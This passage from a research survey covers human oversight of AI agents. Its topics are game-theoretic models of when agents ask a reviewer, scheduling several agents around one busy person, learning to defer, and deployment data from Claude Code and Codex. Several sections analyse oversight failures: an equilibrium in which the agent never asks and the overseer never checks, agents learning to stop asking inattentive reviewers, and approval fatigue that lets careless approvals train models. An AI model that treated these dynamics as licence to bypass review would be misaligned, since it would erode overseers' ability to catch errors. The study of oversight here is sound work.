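Each bracket equals 1 or 0, as in the first section's cost formula. The designers have to specify which actions are unsafe, but they don't need to know the reward that the original system learned from.

The local alignment theorem applies to any version of the game that is a Markov potential game, where each side's value is the common function Φ plus a private term that depends only on the other side's policy. The theorem also requires the ask-burden assumption that the human's private term never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing in a state. Under these conditions, a switch from asking to playing that doesn't lower the agent's value can't lower the human's.

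To prove this, suppose the switch raises the agent's value by 2. The agent's private term depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen by 2. The human's value changes by the same 2 plus the change in the human's private term, and by assumption that change isn't negative. If the human earned a fee for each question, the human's private term might fall by 3, and the human would lose 1 overall.

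The theorem is trivial when both sides receive the same reward, because whatever helps one helps the other, but it is more informative when their rewards differ. For small differences, Overman and Bayati prove an approximate version. If each side's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's return by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This bound can be very loose. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it is 200, four times the penalty for an unsafe action in their gridworld experiment.

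The minimum-oversight theorem concerns joint policies that never allow an unsafe action from a given starting state. If any exist, one of them has the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing. Neither side can reduce this cost by changing its policy alone without making the joint policy unsafe. This follows almost directly from the definition of a minimum, since the safe policies differ only in their oversight costs.

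Designers can replace the safety restriction with a large penalty. Overman and Bayati show that the best joint policy is safe if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

where η is a lower limit on the probability that an unsafe policy leads to a violation. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. If policies can be random, an agent that asks 99.9999% of the time is unsafe but hardly ever causes a violation, so no positive η exists. Restricting the comparison to deterministic policies solves this. The proof also counts late violations at full weight, although discounting makes them matter less, so η should be a discounted probability.

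### Lava and smart locks

In the first of their two experiments, Overman and Bayati trained a system to cross a 10 × 12 grid along dirt paths, then placed lava on its usual route. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so a successful request led to a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The agent and the overseer learned separately by policy gradient, with a table of probabilities for each state.

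The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 updates. Both sides at first intervened in about half of the steps, then settled at 28.2%. The initial 15% already reflects those interventions, since the original system would have crossed all three areas of lava on its route. The final rate is still a lot of oversight, but random corrections may need repeating before the system finds a way around the lava.

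In a variation, the agent received a penalty of 0.05 for asking and the human a penalty of 0.5 for overseeing. The pair still learned to avoid all violations, but the agent asked in about 40% of steps and the human oversaw in about 32%. So in at least 8% of steps the agent asked while the human trusted, which penalised the agent without any benefit. The two rates would be equal at a deterministic equilibrium, so the learners had found safe policies but not an exact deterministic equilibrium.

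The second experiment used language models and 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user giving a party asks the assistant to open a smart lock for everyone on the invitation. The assistant may misread the guest list, and the user hasn't said when access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 converted the scenarios into small decision processes with safe and risky states, and chose the probability of harm for each risk.

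The agent and the "human" were both versions of the same language model with 30 billion parameters. Each had its own small set of trainable weights, and the two learned separately from the common reward. They trained on 114 scenarios, and Overman and Bayati tested them on the other 30. Averages over ten runs were:

| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky states, start of training | about 85% | about 85% |
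| Risky states, after training | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe states, start of training | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| Safe states, after training | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4. This is good evidence that two language models can learn to coordinate oversight without a central critic. Most of the change was in safe states, where the models learned not to ask or oversee unnecessarily.

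The models already did well at risky states because their prompts told them to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or an action could cause harm. The descriptions also pointed out the problem. In the smart lock example, the model read that the user had given a starting time "but no end time". A deployed agent would have to notice the missing end time itself.

The lowest rates in any run were about 98%, which one missed state in about 50 would produce, so the test is too small to measure rare failures. Those failures matter most when errors are irreversible. Overman and Bayati also call these the ten "successful" runs without reporting whether any others failed.

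### Why nobody asking is also an equilibrium

A failed run could have ended with the agent always playing and the overseer always trusting. Suppose the system is about to step into lava. With the costs from the gridworld, the common reward is:

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the overseer trusts, asking reduces the reward by 0.1 without stopping the action, and so does overseeing if the agent plays. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, so playing and trusting is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies to every state, so always playing and always trusting is an equilibrium of the whole game. A larger penalty doesn't help, because neither side can avoid it alone.

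This is consistent with the minimum-oversight theorem, which considers only safe policies. But it limits what we can conclude from the convergence theorem for potential games, which guarantees an equilibrium but not a safe one. Local alignment doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium either. If the overseer always trusts, each switch from asking to playing saves both sides 0.1, so the agent can keep switching, without ever harming the human by the theorem's standard, until it never asks.

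The starting point explains why training avoided this. Let p be the probability that the agent asks, q the probability that the overseer oversees, and h the expected harm from the proposed action. If we ignore later steps, the expected reward is

−h(1 − pq) − c_ask · p − c_over · q

The slope is hq − c_ask for the agent and hp − c_over for the overseer, so the agent learns to ask more often if q is above c_ask/h. For the step into lava, this threshold is 0.1/50, or 0.2%, and the overseer started at about 50%. For the party guests, the harm is 40 with probability 0.8, so h is 32. Both c_ask and c_over are 3, so the threshold is 3/32, or about 9%, and the models started at about 85%.

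The same learners would move the other way if they started with low rates. If both rates were 5% in the smart lock example, both slopes would be 32 × 0.05 − 3 = −1.4, and both sides would learn to intervene even less. Random exploration might not prevent this. The language models picked a random action 10% of the time, so a model that preferred to trust would still oversee in 5% of cases. But if we count only the harm avoided, the oversight rate needed to make asking worthwhile ranges from about 6% to 24% in these scenarios, so 5% would still be too low.

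Real reviewers could fall below such a threshold. If a busy person approves 19 out of 20 requests without reading them, an agent that learns from experience will correctly learn that asking is rarely worthwhile. The models in the experiment were also unusually easy to coordinate because they began as the same model with similar prompts, so they tended to identify the same risks. Overman and Bayati describe tests with human overseers as important future work. Another useful test would start the models at low rates of asking and count how many runs end with none of them asking.

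Designers can remove much of this problem by letting the reviewer see the request before deciding whether to check it, as in ordinary escalation. Overseeing then carries no penalty when the agent doesn't ask. In the smart lock example, checking a request carries a penalty of 3 and prevents an expected harm of 32, so the reviewer learns to check even if the agent only occasionally asks while exploring. Once the reviewer checks more than about 10% of requests, the agent learns to ask more often.

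### From one agent to many

The experiments had one agent and an overseer who was always available. Overman and Bayati note that potential games can include any number of agents, but they leave this extension to future work. If all the players shared a reward and could see the state, the larger game would still be a potential game. If the overseer could also handle every request at once, this larger game would amount to separate copies of the original.

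A limit on the overseer's time changes this. Suppose two agents each face a risk with an expected harm of 32 at once, and the overseer can check only one action. If one agent asks, the total cost is 32 + 3 + 3 = 38. If both ask, it is 41, because the second request adds 3 without preventing any harm. Training on the common reward therefore leads one agent to go ahead with an action that will probably cause harm. The agent needs a third option, to wait, which turns the game into a queue. The local alignment theorem covers agents that ask less often, so it doesn't apply to the congestion that arises when one agent's extra requests delay others.

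The training method would have to change as well. Overman and Bayati updated each language model using only the reward from the current step. This worked because the penalty for a violation came immediately. When an agent joins a queue, the delay to others comes later, so this method would teach it to ignore that cost even if the designers had included it in the common reward. (The next section covers experiments in which a central planner takes such delays into account.)

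## Central planning experiments: several agents asking one person

Wang and colleagues measured how much a team loses when each agent decides whether to ask or carry on without considering the others. No agent learns in their experiments. A central controller is given every probability and cost in advance and makes all the decisions, so the results show the value of coordination separately from the difficulty of learning.

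### Search, work or ask

As described in the first section, these agents never guess a missing requirement, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. They search old records for it, ask the reviewer, or do work that doesn't depend on it. A search or a unit of work takes a full period, and an agent can do either while its question is pending. The reviewer is available in each period with probability a and then answers at most one question. All the tasks start together, and the controller tries to minimise the total cost.

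Even a single agent can have good reason to ask more often when it has other work to do. Suppose a search carries a penalty of 0.1 and has a 50% chance of settling the matter, the reviewer is available half the time, and a period of delay, a question and an answer each carry a penalty of 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent with one unit of work left should ask at once, because the reviewer may answer while it works, whereas a search would postpone the work. The reviewer has a 50% chance of having to answer the first agent and a 75% chance of having to answer the second. Both agents act optimally, so a designer who judged them by how rarely they ask would be wrong to rate the second one worse.

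### Why no local score is always right

With several agents, the controller also has to choose whose question the reviewer answers first. A simple method would give each task a score based on its own situation and answer the highest. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is optimal for every group of tasks, using three tasks with no other work left:

| Task | Cost per period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
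| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The reviewer is always available, a search costs 0.01, and a question and its answer cost 0.1 together. A second search is never useful. The lowest achievable total cost depends on which task gets the first answer:

| Tasks present | A first | B first | C first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

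Without C, the person should answer A first. Answering A while B searches has a cost of 5.11 (5 for delay, 0.1 for the answer and 0.01 for the search). B's search fails 90% of the time, and B then needs an answer at a cost of 1.1, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10. Answering B while A searches has a higher expected total of 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135.

When C is present, answering A first usually leaves both B and C waiting for the reviewer. Answering B first is better, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the reviewer free for C. A score computed from each task's own data would have to rank A above B without C and below B with C, although the data for A and B are the same in both cases.

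Suppose each agent instead reports how much it would gain from an answer now, assuming it could have the reviewer to itself later. A's cost would be 4.1 with an answer now and 4.01 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 5.035 if it searched first, a gain of 0.935. B would gain 0.90 and C 0.50. A controller that picks the agent with the largest gain chooses A in both cases, and with all three tasks present its cost is 3.9% higher than necessary.

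Reversals like this are rare. Adding a third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of 3,942 random cases of the same type, and changed which task the best policy answered first in 0.8%.

### A price for each pair of tasks

The controller could avoid such mistakes by solving the whole problem exactly, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve it exactly only for each task alone and for each pair. If Vᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task i with its own reviewer, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j with one reviewer between them, the pairwise price of shared attention is

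Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

If neither task has work left and neither can find its answer by searching, making the two tasks share a reviewer adds an expected penalty of min(wᵢ, wⱼ)/a, where w is a task's penalty per period of delay and a is the fraction of periods in which the reviewer is available. With delay penalties of 4 and 1 and a reviewer available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the added penalty is 2.

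The estimated cost of a whole group is the sum of all the Vᵢ and all the Δᵢⱼ. In each period, the policy considers plans for all the agents, adds each plan's immediate cost to the estimated cost of what follows, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

For A, B and C, the three prices are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate is 4.1 + 1.1 + 0.6 + 1.9 = 7.70, higher than the true minimum of 7.36. The policy still correctly picks B to be answered first. Once the reviewer has answered one question, at most two remain, and the estimate is exact for two, so the policy is comparing the true costs of answering A, B or C first.

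When no remaining search can succeed, every open question needs the reviewer, and the policy's cost is at most twice the minimum. No such general guarantee exists while searches can still succeed. Wang and colleagues give a test that certifies a bound for an individual case, though it takes about as much computation as solving the case exactly. Across the 815 small cases they tested, the median certified bound was 1.17 times the minimum, and the policy's actual cost never exceeded 1.019 times the minimum.

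Pairwise prices can miss a shortage that only appears in larger groups. Suppose ten agents each have six periods of other work, the reviewer is always available, and only delay is penalised. Any two agents could get answers before they finish their work, so every price starts at zero, and answering now looks no better than answering later. If questions are postponed in such ties, the first answer comes in period 5 and the ten completion times add up to 96 periods. Asking at once reduces the total to 70, the minimum. Wang and colleagues therefore break ties in favour of answering.

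### What ignoring the other agents costs

The main comparison is with a policy that works in the same way but sets every pairwise price to zero, as if each agent had its own reviewer. The table shows how far each policy's cost was above the minimum in 864 cases with three or four tasks:

| Policy | Average gap | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Congestion ignored | 1.24% | 21.0% |
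| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the benefit came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each task. Congestion prices added little on average, but they mattered more when the search cost was high. In cases with four tasks and no other work, they saved 3.9% at a search cost of 1.5 and almost nothing at 0.1. At the higher cost, the policy that ignored congestion made 1.5 searches per case, while the pairwise and optimal policies each made 2.7. It counted what a successful search would save the searching agent, but not the reviewer time it would free for the other agents.

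This loss grows with the number of agents per reviewer. In simulations of larger groups, the pairwise policy saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with the policy that ignored congestion. Each figure is an average over eight cases, and the largest saving in any single case was 19.9%. The groups were too large to solve exactly, but an optimal policy would save at least as much as the pairwise one, so these figures are lower bounds on the loss from ignoring congestion. One reviewer served all 48 tasks, so the result doesn't apply to a company that adds reviewers as it adds agents.

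These percentages don't directly measure what independent learners would lose. Even when it ignored congestion, the controller submitted at most one new question per period and chose which one the reviewer answered. Separate agents might all ask at once, and a reviewer who took questions in order of arrival might leave the urgent one until last. On the other hand, learners would experience real waiting times, so they would at least account for their own place in the queue. They would also have to learn the probabilities that the controller already knew. The results do support the claim that decisions based on each task alone can be nearly good enough for three or four agents, as long as the questions are answered in a sensible order.

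### The same policies with language models

In a further experiment, language models did the work and the policies only decided when each one should search, work or ask. Four agents, all running on the model gpt-6.1-sol, each had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated limit on delivery time. A search gave the agent six documents, and the true limit was among them 24% of the time on the first attempt. A program played the reviewer. The table shows how much the pairwise policy saved compared with ignoring congestion, over ten groups of tasks per setting:

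| Reviewer available | Cost of a search | Average saving | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always | 0.1 | 2.0% | 7.2 |
| always | 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 2.5% | 14.7 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 11.2% | 27.2 |

In the last row, an agent that considers only itself shouldn't search. Once it has asked and finished its other work, a successful search saves 0.5 for the answer and an expected four periods of waiting at 1 per period, for a total of 4.5. With a 24% chance of success, the expected saving is 1.08, less than the 1.5 penalty for searching. But if the other three agents are also waiting and only the reviewer can help them, a success also removes three pairwise penalties of 4 each. The expected saving is then 0.24 × 16.5 = 3.96.

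The standard deviation across the ten groups is 27.2 points, which gives their average a standard error of about 8.6 points, so these runs alone are weak evidence of a saving. The mathematical model predicts a 9.4% saving for this setting, and this figure is more reliable because it averages over 5,000 simulated groups. The language models never misread a document or chose the wrong supplier, so they followed the mathematical model exactly, and the spread came mostly from when the reviewer was available. The experiment shows that agents can carry out such a policy, but it provides little evidence about agents that misjudge what they have found.

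### Other ways to allocate an operator

Research on robot teams offers several ways to allocate a person's time that need less computation. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) studied delivery robots that can get stuck and then need an operator. For each state of each robot, they calculated the Whittle index, which is the charge for help at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would be equally good. Operators go to the robots with the highest indices. Each robot's index is calculated separately, so the method still works with large fleets. In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, its cost was at most 1.13 times the minimum, though it did worse as the number of robots per operator rose.

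The Whittle index scores each agent separately, so it can miss interactions like the one in the example of A, B and C. *Scaled Autonomy* (2019) instead learns a score from the operator's choices of which robot to control, and explicitly assumes that one robot's score doesn't depend on the other robots.

*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) has robots bid for help. Each robot plans as if the operator were always available to it, and bids how much it would gain from being helped now instead of acting alone. These bids are like the gains calculated for A, B and C, so they would favour A whether or not C was present. The method's strength is that it doesn't need to know the operator's skill in advance. A central controller updates an estimate of that skill from the operator's performance, and all the robots use the estimate.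 Robots also bid more when helping them would reveal more about the operator. In two simulated settings, the method did better than that of Dahiya and colleagues, which takes the operator's success rates as given.

A controller that knows exactly how long every task takes, with and without help, can draw up a timetable in advance. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, prove that finding the timetable with the earliest finish for the whole team is NP-hard. Their fast method came within 5% of the best timetable in over 90% of small cases. The differences between scheduling methods shrank as they added robots, whereas Wang and colleagues found that coordination became more valuable with more agents. The results probably differ because the robots in the timetable study can finish every task without help, so one operator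 makes less difference to a large team, while agents that can't finish without an answer are all held up by the same person.

### Learning when to defer to a busy expert

All these methods except the bidding system and *Scaled Autonomy* start with a complete model. Research on learning to defer studies systems that must learn which cases to pass to a human. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can take in a given period, such as a day. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which studies the moderation of posts on online platforms, uses a queue instead of a fixed limit. It weighs the risk of trusting the AI's judgement of a post against the congestion another review would add.

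Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to a language model that answers questions. If a wrong answer costs cₑ, the model is right with probability h, and b questions are waiting for an expert, the system should defer when

cₑ(1 − h) > M(b)

This extends the threshold rule of *Act or Escalate?*, because M(b) includes both the cost of the review and the expected increase in future costs from adding a question to the queue. In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. The threshold for h would be 75% if experts always answered immediately. With experts who completed a review in 35% of rounds, it was never above 69%, and it fell as the queue grew.

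The system doesn't know h at first and can learn it only from the experts. When it accepts an answer, it never finds out whether the answer was right, so after a few lucky results it can stop deferring for good, like the frozen Q-learners in an earlier section. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. The system then defers more while it knows little, but also takes the queue into account. If the true accuracies are not too close to the deferral thresholds, the total loss from learning grows only logarithmically with the number of questions.

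On a set of medical questions, model confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Even when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated confidence as accurate lost 20 to 65 times as much as the best learner on these questions, but it did well on mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative.

This is closer to independent learning than anything else in this section, but a single learner makes all the decisions. If ten such learners shared the experts, the expert time available to each would depend on what the other nine had deferred. The guarantee would then no longer hold, because the proof assumes that the experts' capacity varies randomly according to a fixed distribution.

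### Could a broadcast price replace the controller?

Independent learners can't use the pairwise policy, because it needs every task's data in one place. But the platform could announce a charge per answer, much like Naor's toll, and each learner could respond to it. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because the charge can change when C arrives even though A's own data stay the same.

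Charging every agent the same amount per answer gives the right order in the example. With a charge of λ, A's expected cost is 4.1 + λ if it asks at once and 5.035 + 0.25λ if it searches first, so it searches first when λ is above about 1.25. B searches first only when λ is above 9. Suppose the platform sets λ equal to the increase in the other agents' expected cost when A is answered first. If only B is present, its expected cost rises from 1.10 to 2.00, so λ is 0.90 and A asks at once. If B and C are present, their combined expected cost rises from 2.20 to 3.55, so λ is 1.35 and A searches first. A reviewer who takes the most urgent question first then answers A first in the first case and B first in the second, as the optimal policy does.

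A test with wrong inputs offers indirect evidence that a single number shared by all agents can help. When Wang and colleagues made the policy that ignores congestion underestimate the reviewer's availability by 0.2, its average gap in 144 four-task cases fell by about two thirds, from 1.51% to 0.53%, although no agent knew anything about the others' tasks. Agents that think the reviewer is less available are more willing to search, so the error acts roughly like a penalty for using the reviewer's time.

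The theory behind such charges uses a single price for a shared resource to split a large problem into a separate one for each project, as *Deep reinforcement learning for weakly coupled MDP's with continuous actions* (2024) shows. But the split enforces the resource limit only on average over time. A reviewer who can answer one question per period may still get two in one period and none in the next, so the agents would also need a queue.

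Agents can also overreact to a price. *Coordinated Online Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Coupled Constraints* (2020) describes how, without a correction, all the agents may rush to the cheapest resource, drive up its price, and then rush to the next one. Agents that share one reviewer could alternate between all holding back and all asking, as they do when a queue display is out of date.

Changing a charge makes the players' learning problem non-stationary. In *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) deal with this by letting the players learn quickly while a planner changes the charges slowly. Each player's charge moves towards the cost that player imposes on others. The paper proves that if this process settles, the outcome is best for the group, and gives conditions under which it settles. *Adaptive Incentive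 Design with Learning Agents* (2024) studies a similar mechanism for road tolls and proves that the tolls converge to the best ones if they start close enough.

Neither result covers a queue that carries over from one period to the next, and a charge that changes slowly can't keep up with a queue that fills within minutes. The platform could publish a table with a charge for each queue length and revise it occasionally, so that agents have time to learn between revisions. The 48-task simulations would be a good test, because ignoring congestion raised costs the most there. Separate learners would train with and without the table, and comparing their costs with the pairwise policy's would show how much of the loss the charges recovered.

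## Deployed systems: how far the model fits agents in use

The learners in earlier sections adjusted their policies after seeing the results of their own requests and guesses. Few agents in commercial use seem to do this. Developers, deploying companies and users mostly decide when the agents should ask.

### How deployed agents come to ask

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the basic loop of a coding agent. The model requests a tool, such as a command that edits a file, and the program around it may ask the user for permission before running a sensitive one. Whether the agent also submits a plan for feedback depends on its prompt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in a post on trustworthy agents that users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let the agent read a calendar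 but require approval before it sends an invitation. An agent that follows fixed rules like these isn't learning, and other agents can treat its behaviour as part of a fixed environment.

Companies can also tune a threshold. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. Their source is an August 2025 customer story by Salesforce, a software supplier, and they give no figures on how often or by how much the thresholds change. Lowering a threshold at such times can make sense. In the earlier example based on *Act or Escalate?*, a staff shortage that raised the time lost per answer from 5 to 10 minutes would lower the confidence threshold from 87.5% to 75%. But here the company learns on behalf of all its agents, much like the operator who sets Naor's toll.

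A third method is central training. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing instead of making an assumption. Every copy of the released model then starts with the same tendency to ask. If the developer later trains a new model on records from many deployments, the learning is still central, because one update applies to every copy.

Stored memory comes closer to independent learning. At a conference in May 2026, Anthropic announced that agents could "dream", which Semafor's *Developers worry about job loss at Anthropic’s conference* (2026) explains as reviewing and learning from their previous work. Suppose an agent notes that its reviewer takes two hours to answer on Fridays, and so on Fridays it guesses more often instead of asking. For this problem, that agent counts as an independent learner, even though its weights never change. It is unclear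 whether deployed agents use their memories this way.

| What determines when the agent asks | Who changes it | Independent learner? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission settings and prompts | users and developers | no |
| An adjustable threshold | the company that deploys the agents | no |
| Central training | the developer, at each release | no |
| Notes on the agent's own past work | the agent | yes, if the notes affect when it asks |
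| Notes that all the agents share | the agents together | no |
| Separate weight updates in each deployment | the agent | yes, if it learns from its own results |

No published account appears to describe a commercial agent of the last kind that learns when to escalate. An agent can also combine the methods, as when a centrally trained model keeps notes and works under permission rules.

### How often agents ask and people step in

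Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using Claude to classify what happened. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next), the commonest reasons for stopping were:

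- to offer a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- to obtain missing credentials or access (12%);
- to get approval before acting (11%).

The first and third reasons fit the model of escalation best, because the agent could have guessed instead of asking, whereas an agent without a password usually can't. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so these figures measure how often it asks but not how well it chooses when to ask.

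An independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to log their work with agents, and found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, mostly with corrections and reports of failures. The two studies may be compatible, since an agent that asked in 10% of turns would ask more often than users interrupted but still ask rarely. About 69% of the SWE-chat data came from Claude Code, so the choice of product probably explains little of the difference.

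Some of the high rate of pushback may come from agents guessing when they should ask, but users also push back when an agent writes faulty code from clear instructions, which asking a question would not have prevented.

Approval requests are more common than the frequency of clarification questions might suggest. In a sample of just under a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. But Anthropic could only examine each call in isolation, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

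### How many agents share a person

The problem of a shared reviewer arises only if one person runs several agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how many users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, did this in the week before June 11, 2026. They counted two agents as simultaneous if their turns in separate threads overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About 67.4% of users with organisational accounts and 63.9% of individual users never ran two at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

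About two thirds of outside users, then, had no second Codex agent competing for their attention that week. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI isn't typical, but suggest it may show what use will look like when adoption is easier. Their measure also counts only agents that are working, so an agent that ends its turn with a question probably drops out of the count just as it joins the queue of agents waiting for an answer.

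Anthropic's staff also run many agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for human input.

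Only part of that wait is likely to be due to congestion. An agent also waits when its user is in a meeting, or when it has finished its work and has no new instruction. A user's only agent could wait just as long while the user is at lunch. Hochstein (2026) also points out, in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

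The evidence that requests compete is more direct. One engineer compared the agents to children who report an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a cut finger. Hochstein attributes this to agents having a poor model of the engineer's goals and current situation. The uniform alarm also makes it hard for a reviewer to answer the most urgent question first, as the better policies in the previous section did, because the reviewer can't tell from the requests which one that is. In response, some employees have built an agent that triages requests from the others. It acts as a central scheduler for the reviewer and takes part of the decision away from the individual agents.

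People at Anthropic also can't check everything their agents produce. The study estimated that an employee in engineering or research, reading at 250 words per minute, would need 424 hours to read one week's output, more than ten times a 40-hour work week.

### Changes that need no new weights

An agent's environment can change even if no agent updates its weights, because other people change the agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) captured the requests that successive releases of five coding agents sent to their models. Codex's default model was o4-mini up to release 0.19.0 and gpt-5 after that. A user who installed the update and kept the default therefore had a new agent, which may have differed in when it asked a human.

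A modest change in those habits can have a large effect on the queue. Suppose 30 agents each send the same reviewer two questions in an eight-hour day, and an answer takes 5 minutes on average. The reviewer is busy for 5 hours. If a new model asks 50% more often, that rises to 7.5 hours. With random arrivals and service times like those in Naor's model, but with no agent giving up, the average time from question to answer rises from about 13 minutes to 80. An agent that had learned from its own notes to expect quick answers would now expect a wait that is far too short.

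The model's weights stay fixed between releases, much as policies do during the phases of Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm. But a developer doesn't choose the next model as a best reply to conditions in one reviewer's queue, so the theorem gives no reason to expect successive releases to bring the agents to an equilibrium.

Editing a prompt has the same kind of effect on fewer agents, while an agent's memory can change after every task. We could describe an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory as following one fixed policy that takes the memory as an input. But the memory is hidden state for the other agents, so the agent's behaviour seems to them to drift.

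Whether thresholds make the environment non-stationary depends on how they are set. If a company always uses 75% with two people on duty and 87.5% with five, the rule is fixed and staffing is part of the state. If a manager instead picks a new threshold each morning after looking at yesterday's backlog, the rule changes. The manager may also overcorrect, as agents do when they follow an outdated queue display.

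### Reviewers who change

Human reviewers change too, and heavy use of agents may be one cause. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When agents do most of the work, their users get less practice in the skills they need to judge it and lose track of what the agents are doing. This leaves them less prepared to step in when something goes wrong, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Constant requests for permission also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

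Mitchell and colleagues support this with research on automation, studies of chatbots and accounts by software developers. Experienced developers, for example, treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence about agents in particular is still limited, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "emerging". Much of it shows that people take shortcuts, not that the same reviewer catches fewer errors after a year of supervising agents. A company could test for such a decline by hiding known errors among the approval requests and recording how many each reviewer catches over time.

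Anthropic likewise acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Claude Code's Plan Mode addresses this by having the user review a whole plan before the agent starts, instead of approving each action. This shortens the queue of approval requests, but it makes the review depend more on the plan accurately describing what the agent then does.

Usage data confirm that reviewers' behaviour varies with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and the rise in interruptions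 is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop watching. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors users missed.

As in the Oversight Game, an agent can learn to stop asking an inattentive reviewer. In the earlier example, a guess loses 8 minutes on average and an answer takes 5. Suppose the reviewer always catches the error when reading a request carefully and never otherwise. Asking then prevents an average of 7.2 minutes of repairs if the reviewer reads 90% of requests carefully, but only 4.8 minutes if the reviewer reads 60% carefully, which is less than the 5 minutes an answer takes.

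Hasty approvals may also be quicker, which makes asking more worthwhile. If the average answer takes only a minute, asking remains worthwhile as long as the reviewer reads more than 12.5% of requests. The agents would then keep sending requests to someone who approves most of them unread, and the volume would add to the reviewer's fatigue.

Training could make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, since developers commonly train models on human feedback. If that feedback includes careless approvals, a developer could end up rewarding actions that a careful reviewer would have stopped. This loop could occur entirely through central training, with no independent learners.

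### Copies of one model

Many of the agents that share a reviewer are copies of the same model. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent, a separate agent that works on part of the job. In Codex, as *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes, the main agent sends each subagent a message describing its task. The subagents work on the same files, but each keeps its own conversation and reports back to the main agent when it finishes. In several of the paper's experiments, the same model served as both main agent and subagent.

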